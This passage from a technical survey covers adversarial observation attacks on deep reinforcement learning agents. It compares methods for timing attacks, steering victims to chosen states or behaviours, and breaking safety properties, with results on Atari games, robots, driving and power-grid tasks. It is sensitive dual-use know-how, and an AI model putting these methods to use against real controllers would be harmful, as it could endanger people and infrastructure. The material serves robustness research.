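Here π(*s*, *a*) is the policy's probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. The attacker perturbs the observation at a step when *c*(*s*) is at least a threshold β, so a higher β leads to fewer attacks. For a DQN, Lin and colleagues compute the probabilities with a softmax over the Q-values at a temperature of 1.

That temperature matters here too. When the Q-values lie close together, the gap for *K* actions is roughly

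$$c(s) \approx \frac{\max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)}{K\,T}$$

At a temperature of 1, the rule then ranks states by how much the victim expects to lose by taking the worst action. In the six-action example from the section on FGSM, *c* is about 0.017. At a temperature of 0.01, *c* is above 0.999 in that example and in any state where the best action has a larger lead, so the threshold could no longer separate small mistakes from fatal ones. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* avoids the temperature by measuring a state's importance as the normalised difference between its largest and smallest Q-values.

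Lin and colleagues tested the rule on Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command, with victims trained by DQN and A3C. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack to make the victim take its least preferred action. On average, attacking 25% of the steps cut the reward as much as attacking all of them. DQN victims were more vulnerable than A3C victims in most of the games, but not in Pong. Because the experiment measured only reward, it supports the timing rule well but is weak evidence that an attacker can control the victim's behavior.

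A large gap between Q-values marks a step where a mistake would greatly reduce the agent's return, but forcing that mistake also tends to require a larger perturbation. Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that in some papers the attacker instead acts only when the Q-values vary little between actions, in order to stay hidden. An attacker with a tight limit on each perturbation may also have to attack at such steps, even though each attack does less damage.

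### Timing by the value of the state

In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) timed their attacks by the victim's estimate of future reward from the current state, reasoning that the attacker should strike when the agent is close to scoring. They attacked an A3C agent playing Pong, using untargeted FGSM perturbations with ε = 0.001.

| When the attacker perturbs a frame | Perturbed frames per game | Effect |
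|---|---|---|
| Every tenth frame | about 125 | weak |
| When the estimated value is above 1.4 | about 120 | much stronger |
| Every frame, with a new perturbation every tenth frame | all | as strong as a new perturbation for every frame |

The first two rows use nearly the same number of perturbations, so the difference in results comes from their placement. The value rule attacks when the estimated value is high, which probably lasts several frames, so it also attacks in bursts, while the fixed schedule attacks single frames ten apart. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* that keeping the paddle from the ball in Pong and Breakout took at least two attacked steps, so isolated attacks might fail however well they are timed. Testing bursts at random moments would have shown how much the value estimate itself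 contributed.

The value can be high even when the next action doesn't matter. For example, once the ball has passed the opponent, the agent will score whatever it does, so an attack then achieves nothing. The preference gap is a better guide in principle because it compares actions with each other, though Kos and Song did not test it against the value.

In the last row, a perturbation computed for one frame still worked on the next nine, so the attacker could reuse it and get the full effect with a tenth of the computation.

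### Where the preference gap goes wrong

Sun and colleagues retested the preference-gap rule on TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The rule often triggered attacks while the car was driving straight. The agent earns a lot of reward there and strongly prefers its chosen steering, but it has time to recover from a mistake. Near a corner the car is less stable, and one wrong turn can cause a crash.

Their own method, the critical point attack, looks ahead instead. The attacker trains a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and then proceeds as follows:

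1. Predict where the victim will be *M* steps from now if left alone.
2. For every possible sequence of induced actions over the next *N* steps, predict where the victim will be instead.
3. Compare the two outcomes with a measure of danger, such as the car's distance from the centre of the road.
4. If some sequence changes that measure by more than a threshold, induce it. Otherwise wait one step and repeat.

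This method chooses the moment and the actions together, and it would find the drift in the driving example. For TORCS, Sun and colleagues used *N* = 1 and *M* = 3 and compared 200 steering angles at each step. They correctly predicted which attacks would cause a crash 81.5% of the time.

The attacker has to define the measure of danger. Sun and colleagues tried using the predicted reward, but the predictions became inaccurate over longer horizons. For Pong and Breakout, they combined the distance between ball and paddle with the probability that the ball was heading for the agent's edge. They predicted the console's memory instead of the screen because the screen does not give the ball's position directly, so an attacker who sees only pixels would have a harder task.

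They also trained an antagonist, an attacking agent that needs no measure of danger. At each step it outputs a target action and a probability of attacking. Its reward is the negative of the victim's. The table shows how many attacked steps each method needed to have a similar effect.

| Method | Pong | Breakout | TORCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference gap | 6 | 5 | about 80 |
| Antagonist | 3 | 3 | not tested |
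| Critical point attack | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The Atari figures probably cover one rally or one life rather than a whole game. Sun and colleagues give the 6 steps in Pong as 9.0% of all steps, which implies an episode of about 67 steps. This choice of episode may partly explain the difference from the 25% that Lin and colleagues found.

In four simulated robot tasks, the antagonist needed to attack between one and five steps. All these attacks used Carlini-Wagner perturbations, which Sun and colleagues say have a 100% success rate. They limited the number of attacked steps but not the size of each perturbation. Two steps with large perturbations may be easier to notice than six with small ones, but Sun and colleagues did not test this with a detector. Lin and colleagues also argue that fewer attacks are harder to detect, but they did not test it either.

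### Leading the victim to a chosen state

Besides lowering the score, an attacker may want to bring the victim to a chosen future state, such as a car touching a certain obstacle. Lin and colleagues' enchanting attack tries to do this in *H* steps by finding actions that lead to the state and making the victim take them.

To find the actions, the attacker first trains a video model that predicts future frames from the current state and a list of actions. It then searches with the cross-entropy method, which despite its name has nothing to do with the cross-entropy loss:

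1. Draw 2,000 random action sequences of length *H*.
2. Use the video model to predict the final frame for each one, and rank the sequences by its Euclidean distance from the target frame.
3. Keep the best 400, and adjust the probabilities for each step so that the next draw resembles them.
4. After five rounds, take the sequence that ends closest to the target.

The attacker uses a Carlini-Wagner perturbation to induce only the first action of this sequence, then plans again from the next state. Replanning matters because the search assumes full control of the victim, and if a perturbation fails, the rest of the old plan starts from the wrong state. It also takes a lot of computation, since five rounds of 2,000 sequences at *H* = 40 require 400,000 predicted frames for one action. This is workable in an emulator, which can be paused during the search, but not in a moving car.

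To find target states for the test that the victim could reach, Lin and colleagues let the victim play to a certain point and saved the game. They then took *H* random actions and recorded the resulting state. Finally, they restored the saved game and tried to steer the victim to that state. They used ten starting points per game and values of *H* from 1 to 120. An attack succeeded if the final frame came within a fixed distance of the target frame.

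With *H* below 40, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the several randomly moving enemies in both games. The video model could not predict these enemies well, so the attacker planned from inaccurate predictions. The success measure may also have lowered the success rate, because the target frame includes the enemies, and a victim in exactly the right place could count as a failure if the enemies had moved elsewhere.

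The 70% figure is the first in this section to measure control instead of damage, but the targets may have been fairly easy. Random actions tend to cancel out, so many targets probably lay close to the starting point. Some could also have been close to where the victim was going anyway, and measuring how often an unattacked victim reaches the targets would show how many. Driving a car into an obstacle is harder, because the victim will try to avoid it at every step the attacker fails to control.

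### Attacks that break a stated property

Some goals are hard to describe as a single state. For example, an attacker might want a taxi to pick up its passenger and then never deliver them, which requires the taxi to keep driving competently and refuel. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022) expresses such goals in a formal logic and calculates how much an attack changes their probability.

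Model checking uses a complete description of the environment that lists every state, every action and the probability of each result. Once a trained policy fixes the action in each state, the only randomness left is in the results of those actions, so a program can calculate the exact probability that the taxi ever runs out of fuel with a passenger on board. Gross and colleagues run this calculation with and without an attack and call the difference the property impact. In their simpler attack, the attacker uses FGSM to perturb one input number, choosing the one with the largest property impact.

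The stronger method finds the best attack on a given input number. In each state, it tries every allowed change to that number. The inputs are whole numbers, so a budget of 1 leaves three options: subtract 1, add 1 or do nothing. The method records which actions the victim would take, then calculates the highest probability of the bad outcome that the attacker can achieve by choosing among those actions in every state. The result includes a perturbation for each state. Unlike the victim's Q-values, this calculation accounts for later attacks, and it uses only actions that the attacker can induce.

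The table shows the change in probability for five outcomes. The last column is ordinary untargeted FGSM on the whole observation.

| Outcome | Altered input and budget | Best attack on that input | FGSM on that input | FGSM on all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi keeps driving and never delivers its passenger | job-done signal, 1 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger on board | fuel, 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
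| Trading agent goes bankrupt | selling price, 1 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Agent hits an obstacle within 100 steps | obstacle position, 1 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Power grid has a blackout within 100 steps | non-renewable supply, 1 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

Untargeted FGSM does well on collisions and blackouts, which almost any bad control will cause. It fails on the first two, where the taxi has to do some things correctly before it fails, because a taxi that acts at random is unlikely to pick up a passenger. This result is the clearest evidence so far that choosing the target actions can matter more than disrupting the victim as strongly as possible.

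The budgets are not small, since a budget of 2 is a fifth of the range of the taxi's 10-unit tank. The method also needs the full model of the environment, and the program has to hold every reachable state in memory, so Gross and colleagues used a simplified version of the Atari game Freeway with fewer pixels. Their simpler attack needs less memory than the optimal one because it tracks a single action in each state instead of all the actions the attacker could induce.

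### Learning when and what to attack

In larger environments, an attacker can learn the timing by trial and error. Li, Pan and Cambria trained a DQN with two actions, "attack" and "do nothing", to decide when to perturb another DQN's observations. Half of its reward is the share of attacks that change the victim's action minus the share of steps attacked, and the other half is the victim's loss of score. With PGD perturbations, the trained attacker scored 0.98 on this reward in Pong, against 0.87 for the preference-gap method and 0.81 for uniform attacks, and it also led in the other four games. However, it was the only one of the three methods trained to maximize this reward.

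In Li and colleagues' Pong experiments, the victim's score fell to −9.38 in one case with attacks on 56% of the steps, and to −11.44 in another with attacks on only 4%. The learned timing did not transfer well between games. An attacker trained on Seaquest scored 0.04 on Pong. Any change of action counted as a success, so the experiments tested when to attack, not which action to induce.

Work since 2025 has mostly improved the search for critical states. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a Transformer to predict how much an attack on a team of agents would lower the team's Q-values, summed over several steps, for each upcoming step at which the attack could start. The attacker can start only a limited number of attacks and chooses the steps with the largest predicted loss. This corrects the main fault of the preference gap, which measures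 the effect of only one step. For walking robots, *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a mask to concentrate the perturbation on vulnerable states, such as certain leg positions. It did more damage than the two other attacks in the comparison, especially at larger budgets.

Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, find critical states by experiment. They train a second policy to choose the states where replacing the victim's action with a random one would lower the return most, within a limit on the number of replacements. They use the result to train an opponent that disrupts the victim through the opponent's own moves, without altering observations, but the same search could be used to time an observation attack. It would favour states where most wrong actions do serious harm. If only one action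 in 18 is disastrous, a random replacement will usually miss it, so a targeted attacker relying on this search would miss one of its best opportunities.

Other methods separate the choice of action from the computation of the perturbation. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes a 2022 attack where one part picks the direction to push the victim's action and another finds the perturbation that pushes it that way. The paper treats timing as a separate line of research, concerned with efficiency and stealth. Jiang and colleagues describe a recent attack that separates the decision of when to intervene from how, and takes its perturbations from a database built beforehand.

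Splitting the problem makes each part easier to learn, but the best moment to attack can depend on the target action. In the driving example, the victim's Q-values differ by 5 points in the middle of the road and by 99 at the edge. An attacker who waits for a difference of at least 10 would not attack at the first step, so the car would never reach the edge.

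## Following a whole target policy

An attacker can treat when to attack, which action to induce and which pixels to change as parts of one plan. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) showed that finding the best plan is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the attacker is the agent and the victim is part of the environment.

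### The attacker's own decision process

The victim's policy π stays fixed. At each step the attacker sees the true state *s* and picks a false state *s̃* from a permitted set *B*(*s*), such as all states within ε of *s*. The victim chooses its action from *s̃*, but the environment moves on from *s*. If *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s*′, the attacker faces these probabilities:

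$$p^{\text{att}}(s' \mid s, \tilde{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s})\, p(s' \mid s, a)$$

They depend only on the current state and the attacker's choice, so the attacker has an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a reinforcement learning problem. Zhang and colleagues call the whole arrangement a state-adversarial MDP. The lowest return the attacker can force from each state satisfies

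$$V(s) = \min_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[r + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

In a small environment, a computer can find these values by starting from any guess and repeatedly recomputing the right-hand side until they stop changing. For a deterministic victim, this is the same calculation that gives the attacked values *Q*<sup>att</sup> in the previous section, because choosing a false state is equivalent to choosing one of the actions the attacker can induce.

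Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states. The victim should take action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in states 2 and 3. An attacker can make it choose wrongly every time by showing it state 2 when it is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in state 2 or 3. Its return then falls to zero. This attacker wouldn't affect a victim that acted at random, because such a victim ignores what it observes.

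McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, let the attacker have any reward *g*. They give two main examples:

$$g = -r \qquad\text{or}\qquad g = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi^{\dagger}(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

One attacker tries to make the victim lose, while another tries to make it choose the same action as a target policy π† as often as possible. Maximising these matches can keep the victim from ever going where π† would have taken it. If π† leads to states where the victim resists the attack at every step, the attacker may score better by keeping it in states where its own policy already agrees with π†.

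The attacker doesn't need a description of the environment or the victim's policy, because it can learn by attacking the victim repeatedly and observing what happens. McMahan and colleagues tested the full calculation on a 10 × 10 grid. The victim crosses from corner to corner in at most 20 steps, earns 1 for each step at the goal and loses 20 each time it enters lava. Its return is 3 without an attack. The attacker could interfere only in two regions near the edges. The best observation attack cut the return to −100, while an attacker who could replace the victim's actions directly cut it to −160. The observation attack probably did less damage because it can induce only actions that the victim would take in some other state.

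McMahan and colleagues also prove that the computing time needed to find the best attack grows only polynomially with the size of the environment. This helps an attacker on a grid of 100 cells, but not with Atari images, where 28,224 numbers with 256 possible values each can form about 10<sup>67,970</sup> different states.

### Choosing an action instead of an image

A learning attacker doesn't have to visit every state, but it still has to discover useful perturbations. Zhang and several of the same colleagues published SA-RL in 2021, which trains an attacking agent whose action is the perturbed state. It works well on simulated robots with a few dozen inputs. On an Atari game, the attacking agent must output 28,224 numbers and learn from the score which of them mattered.

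*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) tested SA-RL on a DQN playing Pong. (This Sun is not the lead author of the critical point attack paper.) The victim averaged 20 points under attack and 21 without it. SA-RL might have done better with longer training, since it had only as many steps as the paper's own, more efficient method.

Targeted attacks make the attacker's learning problem much smaller. If the victim is deterministic, any two perturbations that induce the same action have the same consequences, so the attacker only needs to learn which of at most 18 actions to induce. A method such as PGD can then compute the perturbation. This works as well as learning the perturbations directly, as long as the method finds a suitable perturbation whenever one exists.

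Frame stacking complicates this because two perturbations that induce the same immediate action can affect later decisions differently. McMahan and colleagues handle victims with memory by adding the remembered history to the attacker's state, which makes the problem even larger.

*Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019) limits the attacker to either perturbing the state towards the action with the lowest Q-value or leaving it alone. This choice is easy to learn, but the attacker could never choose the drift in the previous section's driving task, because braking has a lower Q-value.

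### The two-stage attack

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) completely separates the plan from the perturbations. In the first stage, the attacker trains an ordinary agent in the victim's environment with the sign of the reward reversed, which produces a "deceptive policy", π⁻. For Atari games, this took 1 million steps, a tenth of the number used to train the DQN victim.

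In the second stage, the attacker perturbs each state to bring the victim's action probabilities close to those of the deceptive policy:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s+\delta)\, \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s+\delta)}{\pi^{-}(a \mid s)}$$

The sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is large when the victim gives a high probability to an action that the deceptive policy avoids. Once the attacker has the deceptive policy, each time step is a standard targeted attack, which Qiaoben and colleagues carry out with FGSM or ten iterations of PGD.

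A small grid shows why an attacker needs a plan. A red cell gives +1, a grey cell gives −1, every other cell gives 0, and the episode ends at the red or grey cell. Every best route and every worst route passes through one green cell and moves right from it. The victim prefers to move right at the green cell, and an untargeted attacker who perturbs every step pushes it away from that action, which blocks the routes to both the red and grey cells. To cause the worst outcome, the attacker has to leave the victim alone at the green cell and mislead it afterwards.

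Attacking only at selected steps solves that example, but it does not work in every case. Suppose the victim would move right from the green cell and the untargeted method makes it move down. The attacker can choose only between right and down. If the grey cell lies in a third direction, the attacker cannot send the victim there by choosing when to attack.

### When a targeted attack is stronger

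Qiaoben and colleagues conclude that targeted attacks can produce every attacked policy that untargeted ones can, and more. Their theorem holds for "an appropriate noise level" and an appropriate set of target policies, and the proof places no limit on either. Wu and colleagues summarise the result without these conditions, saying that targeted attacks have "stronger exploration capabilities in function space".

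For a deterministic victim, the claim also holds under a fixed budget if the attacker can choose any target and the method always succeeds when the target is reachable, because the attacker could then target whatever action an untargeted attack would cause. Real attackers meet neither condition. If the chosen target is unreachable, the victim may still take its preferred action, whereas an untargeted attack would at least have caused a mistake.

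Another of their theorems gives a condition under which the two-stage attack beats any given rival. In every state, the ratio of the victim's probability for each action to the deceptive policy's must be close to 1. A DQN puts all its probability on one action, so this condition is hard to meet if the victim is a DQN and the deceptive policy spreads its probability over several actions. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

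### What the two-stage attack achieved

The table shows the average returns of DQN victims over five episodes. All attacks on a game had the same L2 budget, but the budget differed between games.

| Attack | Qbert | Pong | Space Invaders | BeamRider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,402.1 | 20.5 | 509.0 | 2,251.5 |
| Untargeted, FGSM | 275.0 | −20.6 | 79.5 | 189.2 |
| Untargeted, 10-step PGD | 210.0 | −21.0 | 171.8 | 211.2 |
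| Lowest Q-value as target, FGSM | 192.5 | −19.0 | 101.0 | 134.2 |
| Lowest Q-value as target, 10-step PGD | 157.5 | −19.7 | 96.0 | 149.6 |
| Two-stage, FGSM | 193.8 | −21.0 | 47.0 | 308.0 |
| Two-stage, 10-step PGD | 13.8 | −21.0 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

With PGD, the two-stage attack reduced scores in all four games to nearly the lowest possible. With FGSM, it did worse than both other FGSM attacks on BeamRider and no better than the lowest-Q-value rule on Qbert. Planning the actions helped little unless the method could induce them, which fits Hussenot and colleagues' finding that FGSM can't reliably select a particular action. The untargeted attack gained little from PGD and did worse with it on Space Invaders, because an attacker who will accept any mistake needs less accuracy.

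The pattern is weaker for other victims. Against policies trained with A2C, which output action probabilities, PGD left the victim with fewer points than FGSM did on Space Invaders (26.6 against 80.4) and BeamRider (188.3 against 455.4), but with more on Qbert (301.0 against 47.0). The three other attacks in that comparison also did better on Qbert with FGSM, usually by a factor of about two, so the cause is probably something about PGD on that victim, such as its step size, rather than the deceptive policy.

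Qiaoben and colleagues didn't report how often the victims took the deceptive policy's actions. The near-zero scores suggest that the victims often did, but in a game such as Pong, the other attacks achieved practically the same score without a long-term plan.

### PA-AD: learning what the victim can be made to do

The deceptive policy learns with full control of the agent, but the attacker has a limited perturbation budget. In the driving task, the worst plan for the victim is to drift to the edge and then leave the road. Suppose no perturbation within the budget can make the victim leave the road. The deceptive policy still selects drifting, so the victim drifts, steers back and loses 1 point. An attacker who knew about the limit would make the victim brake twice and lose 10 points.

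PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), the method that Sun, Zheng and colleagues propose, avoids this by learning from attacks on the real victim. Its two parts, a director and an actor, repeat three steps:

1. The director, a reinforcement learning agent, looks at the true state and decides how the victim's behaviour should change.
2. The actor, an optimisation method that needs no training, computes a perturbation within the budget that changes it that way.
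3. The victim acts, and the director receives the negative of the victim's reward.

If the victim is deterministic, the director chooses a target action and the actor maximises that action's margin over the strongest alternative. If the actor fails, the poor result trains the director to choose a different target. In the driving task, it would learn to choose braking. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* also uses data from perturbed runs. It records states, actions and rewards under random or gradient perturbations and tunes its attack on them.

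If the victim is stochastic, the director outputs a direction *d* in which to push the action probabilities. This is a list of one number per action, adding up to zero because a gain for one action is a loss for others. The actor then solves

$$\max_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} \lVert \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s}) - \pi(\cdot \mid s) \rVert \quad \text{with } \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s}) - \pi(\cdot \mid s) \text{ pointing along } d$$

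The director's output has at most 18 numbers in an Atari game, far fewer than the 28,224 that SA-RL needs.

### The outermost boundary

An attacked policy lies on the outermost boundary if no perturbation within the budget could push the victim's policy further in the same direction. Sun and colleagues prove that at least one of the most damaging attacked policies always lies on this boundary. The attacker therefore only needs to search over directions, pushing as far as the budget allows in each one.

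The reason is easiest to see in a single state. Suppose the victim takes three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and they lead to attacked values of 10, 6 and 2. The expected value is 8.8. Moving 0.3 of the probability from the best action to the worst lowers it to 6.4, and moving 0.5 lowers it to 4.8. The expected value falls at a constant rate of 8 per unit of probability moved, so if shifting probability in some direction lowers the value at all, the attacker should shift as much as the budget allows.

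PA-AD's best director is guaranteed to give the strongest possible attack only if the actor solves its problem exactly, by finding the furthest reachable point in the requested direction. No practical method can guarantee this with a neural network. Sun and colleagues' actor searches for an approximate solution, using a penalty for straying from that direction. Reinforcement learning also doesn't guarantee that the director will find its own best policy.

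### How PA-AD performed

Sun and colleagues attacked DQN agents in seven Atari games under very small L-infinity budgets and averaged each result over 1,000 episodes. The table shows five of the games.

| Game | Budget | No attack | Untargeted, with momentum | Lowest Q-value as target | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 52 | 88 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −14 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
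| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 15,823 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 15 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 2,337 | 6,468 | 8,152 | 2,304 |

PA-AD had the lowest average in every game, although its lead on Seaquest was negligible. The budget for Pong is about a twentieth of one grey level, so the attack works only on unrounded pixel values. Aiming for the lowest Q-value did worse than the untargeted attack in four of these games. One likely reason is that this rule often chooses a target that such a small perturbation can't reach, whereas the director can learn to avoid those targets.

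Tests on simulated robots allow a rough comparison with the two-stage attack. Qiaoben and colleagues ran separate tests on similar victim agents, with nearly the same budgets except on Walker.

| Robot | Inputs | Budget | No attack | SA-RL | PA-AD | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 636 | 160 | 112 (budget 0.07) |
| Walker | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 1,086 | 804 | −30 (budget 0.15) |
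| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | −660 | −356 | −315 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | −872 | −2,580 | −841 |

PA-AD's advantage was largest on Ant, which has by far the most inputs, but SA-RL did more damage on HalfCheetah. An exact version of PA-AD would do at least as much damage as any other attack with the same budget, so its approximations evidently weakened it on HalfCheetah. Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD also needs the victim's weights.

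### An adversarial reward in Pong

All of these attackers tried to minimise the agent's return. *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (Tretschk, Oh and Fritz, 2018) gave the attacker a different goal. In Pong, the attacker earned a point whenever the ball hit the central fifth of the opponent's edge, whether or not the opponent was there to hit it back. To score well, the attacker had to make the agent play skilfully towards this goal instead of its own.

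Tretschk and colleagues put a second network in front of the victim, which takes in the four stacked frames and outputs a perturbation. The victim then chooses its action using its Q-values for the perturbed frames. They trained the two networks together as a single DQN learning the new reward, but kept the victim's weights frozen. The gradient passes back through the victim to the perturbation network, so that network's updates reflect how each pixel affects the Q-values. This gradient, which SA-RL lacks, helps explain how the attack could learn perturbations for whole images directly.

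Tretschk and colleagues attacked eight trained victims, each with its own perturbation network. Without an attack, the victims collected about 100 centre points in 40,000 frames by accident. Under attack, they collected far more, about as many as agents trained from scratch for the centre reward. The perturbations could have an L2 length of up to 2.82, the same as changing every input value by 0.017, or about four grey levels. Tretschk and colleagues say that these changes are visible but would not bother a human player.

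For comparison, they adapted Behzadan and Munir's method to trained victims. A DQN trained for the centre reward supplied the target action at each step, and they used FGSM to try to make the victim take it. This is one of the most direct tests of the 2017 proposal because it combines an adversarial policy, a classifier attack and the attacker's own goal.

| Victims | Training | Steps with the target action | Centre reward under FGSM |
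|---|---|---|---|
| Three published agents | 200 million frames | 49% to 61% | well below the perturbation network's |
| Five of their own agents | 80 million frames | 86% to 95% | about equal to the perturbation network's |

The proposal worked on five victims but largely failed on the three published agents. Tretschk and colleagues suspect that longer training and a different schedule of random actions made these three harder to attack, but the experiment can't separate the two causes. FGSM was the weak part, since the perturbation network could steer the same three agents to the goal. PGD might have done so too, but Tretschk and colleagues didn't test it.

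### Behaviours chosen by preference

A centre hit is easy to define in code. It is harder to write a reward for "handle the object carelessly" or "dance on one leg". RAT, an attack that Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, propose, learns the goal from comparisons instead. A teacher watches pairs of short clips and picks the one closer to the desired behaviour. A reward model learns to predict these choices:

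$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Here *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub> are the total rewards the model assigns to the two clips. If clip 1 scores 2 points higher, the model predicts that the teacher will prefer it 88% of the time.

RAT then trains an "intention policy" on the learned reward, which has the same role as the deceptive policy in the two-stage attack but aims for the desired behaviour instead of a low score. At the same time, a separate network learns perturbations that bring the victim's action distribution close to the intention policy's. A weighting function makes some states count more in this training, so that the attacker concentrates on those that decide whether the behaviour succeeds.

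Bai and colleagues tested RAT on robot arms that had each learned one of eight tasks, such as opening a window or locking a door. In one set of tests, the attacker wanted the arm to move the object to within 5 centimetres of a wrong location. In the other, the attacker wanted the arm to do the opposite of its trained task, such as closing the window instead of opening it. The table gives success rates averaged over the eight tasks.

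| Attack | Wrong location | Opposite task |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 1% |
| PA-AD, learned reward | 1% | 26% |
| SA-RL, learned reward | 13% | 14% |
| SA-RL, true reward for the attacker's goal | 63% | 24% |
| RAT | 85% | 91% |

PA-AD also failed on most tasks when it had the true reward. Bai and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the states an attacked victim visits and those that the desired behaviour passes through. PA-AD can explore only by misleading the victim, so it may never encounter a closed window and the reward that comes with it. An intention policy can practise closing windows directly. This problem hardly arises in RoadRunner or Pong, because even clumsy attacks lower the score, which gives the director feedback on its progress.

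Experiments that removed parts of RAT support this explanation. Without the intention policy, success fell from 99.1% to 21.7% on one drawer-opening test and from 84.4% to zero on a tap-opening test. Removing the weighting function had less effect, lowering the drawer result to 91.3% and slightly raising the tap result to 89.8%.

In these tests, a program that always gave the correct answer supplied between 1,000 and 9,000 preference labels per task. Human labels would contain mistakes and take time to collect. Bai and colleagues also made a simulated cheetah run backwards and a two-legged walker balance on one foot. They illustrate these behaviours with pictures, which show that the attack can cause them but not how often it does.

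*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) gives the attacker prerecorded examples of a robot performing its task safely. From these, the attacker builds its own copy of a suitable policy and a model of the safety constraints, then uses both to search for a perturbation at each step. The target is behaviour that breaks a safety limit, which may still earn the victim a high reward. The attacker never sees the true safety rules, so its success depends on how well it can infer what is unsafe from safe examples alone.

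### Action match, behaviour match and lost reward

These experiments measure success in three ways. Action match is the share of steps on which the victim takes the target action. Behaviour match is how often, or how fully, the victim does what the attacker wants, such as closing the window or hitting the centre. Lost reward is the fall in the victim's own return.

A high action match doesn't guarantee the target behaviour. Suppose the target policy drives normally for 100 steps except for a left turn at one junction. A victim that misses only the turn has an action match of 99% but ends up in the wrong place. A victim that takes the turn but brakes at different moments from the target policy may match on far fewer steps and still arrive. In Pong, the agent has six possible actions but the paddle moves only up and down, so some actions must have the same effect, and mismatches between those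 are harmless.

Action match also needs a baseline, because the victim may agree with the target policy without an attack. If *m* is the match under attack and *m*<sub>0</sub> is how often the victim would have agreed anyway, the attacker's share of the remaining steps is

$$\frac{m - m_0}{1 - m_0}$$

If *m* is 55%, *m*<sub>0</sub> is 40% and the attack doesn't break any existing matches, the attacker has created matches on only a quarter of the steps where the two policies disagreed. The right way to find *m*<sub>0</sub> is to feed the victim's network the unperturbed versions of the states it visited under attack, since an unattacked run would visit different states. Tretschk and colleagues give no such baseline for their 49% to 61%, so FGSM's control over those victims may have been weaker than these figures suggest. They do give a baseline for behaviour match, which is the 100 centre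 points that the victims scored by accident.

Lost reward can point in the wrong direction altogether. When Hussenot and colleagues made a DQN copy a better player, a successful targeted attack raised the victim's return. Even for attackers who want a low score, the link between changed actions and lost reward is loose. Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss can't exceed

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, D$$

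where *R*<sub>max</sub> is the size of the largest one-step reward and *D* is the largest shift in action probabilities that the attacker can cause in any state, on a scale from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of *R*<sub>max</sub>*D* is 19,802. No policy can lose more than 200 times *R*<sub>max</sub> in any case, so the bound is informative only when *D* is below about 0.01. For a DQN, *D* is 1 as soon as the attacker can change its action in a single state.

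## Attacking during training and without the victim's weights

An attacker without the victim's weights computes perturbations on a replica. A perturbation transfers if it also works on the victim. Behzadan and Munir's 2017 attack relies on transfer because the attacker never sees the victim's weights, which keep changing while the victim learns.

### Transfer between policies

Before running the full attack, Behzadan and Munir checked whether perturbations transfer between networks. They applied the FGSM and JSMA perturbations from their crafting test on Pong to a second network with a similar architecture, trained on the same stored experience. More than 70% of the perturbations from both methods also affected the second network.

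They do not say whether "affect" means that the second network took the chosen action or only that it changed its action. If any change counts, a network that gave up its preferred action 70% of the time and picked at random between the other two actions in their version of Pong would take the chosen one only 35% of the time.

Huang and colleagues tested how well untargeted FGSM perturbations transfer between policies, measuring the damage as lost return. For each game, they computed perturbations on one well-trained policy and applied them to another. The perturbations did less damage than white-box ones when the two policies shared a training algorithm but had different random starting weights, and less still when the algorithms differed. Even across algorithms, they significantly lowered the return in most games, especially at larger budgets.

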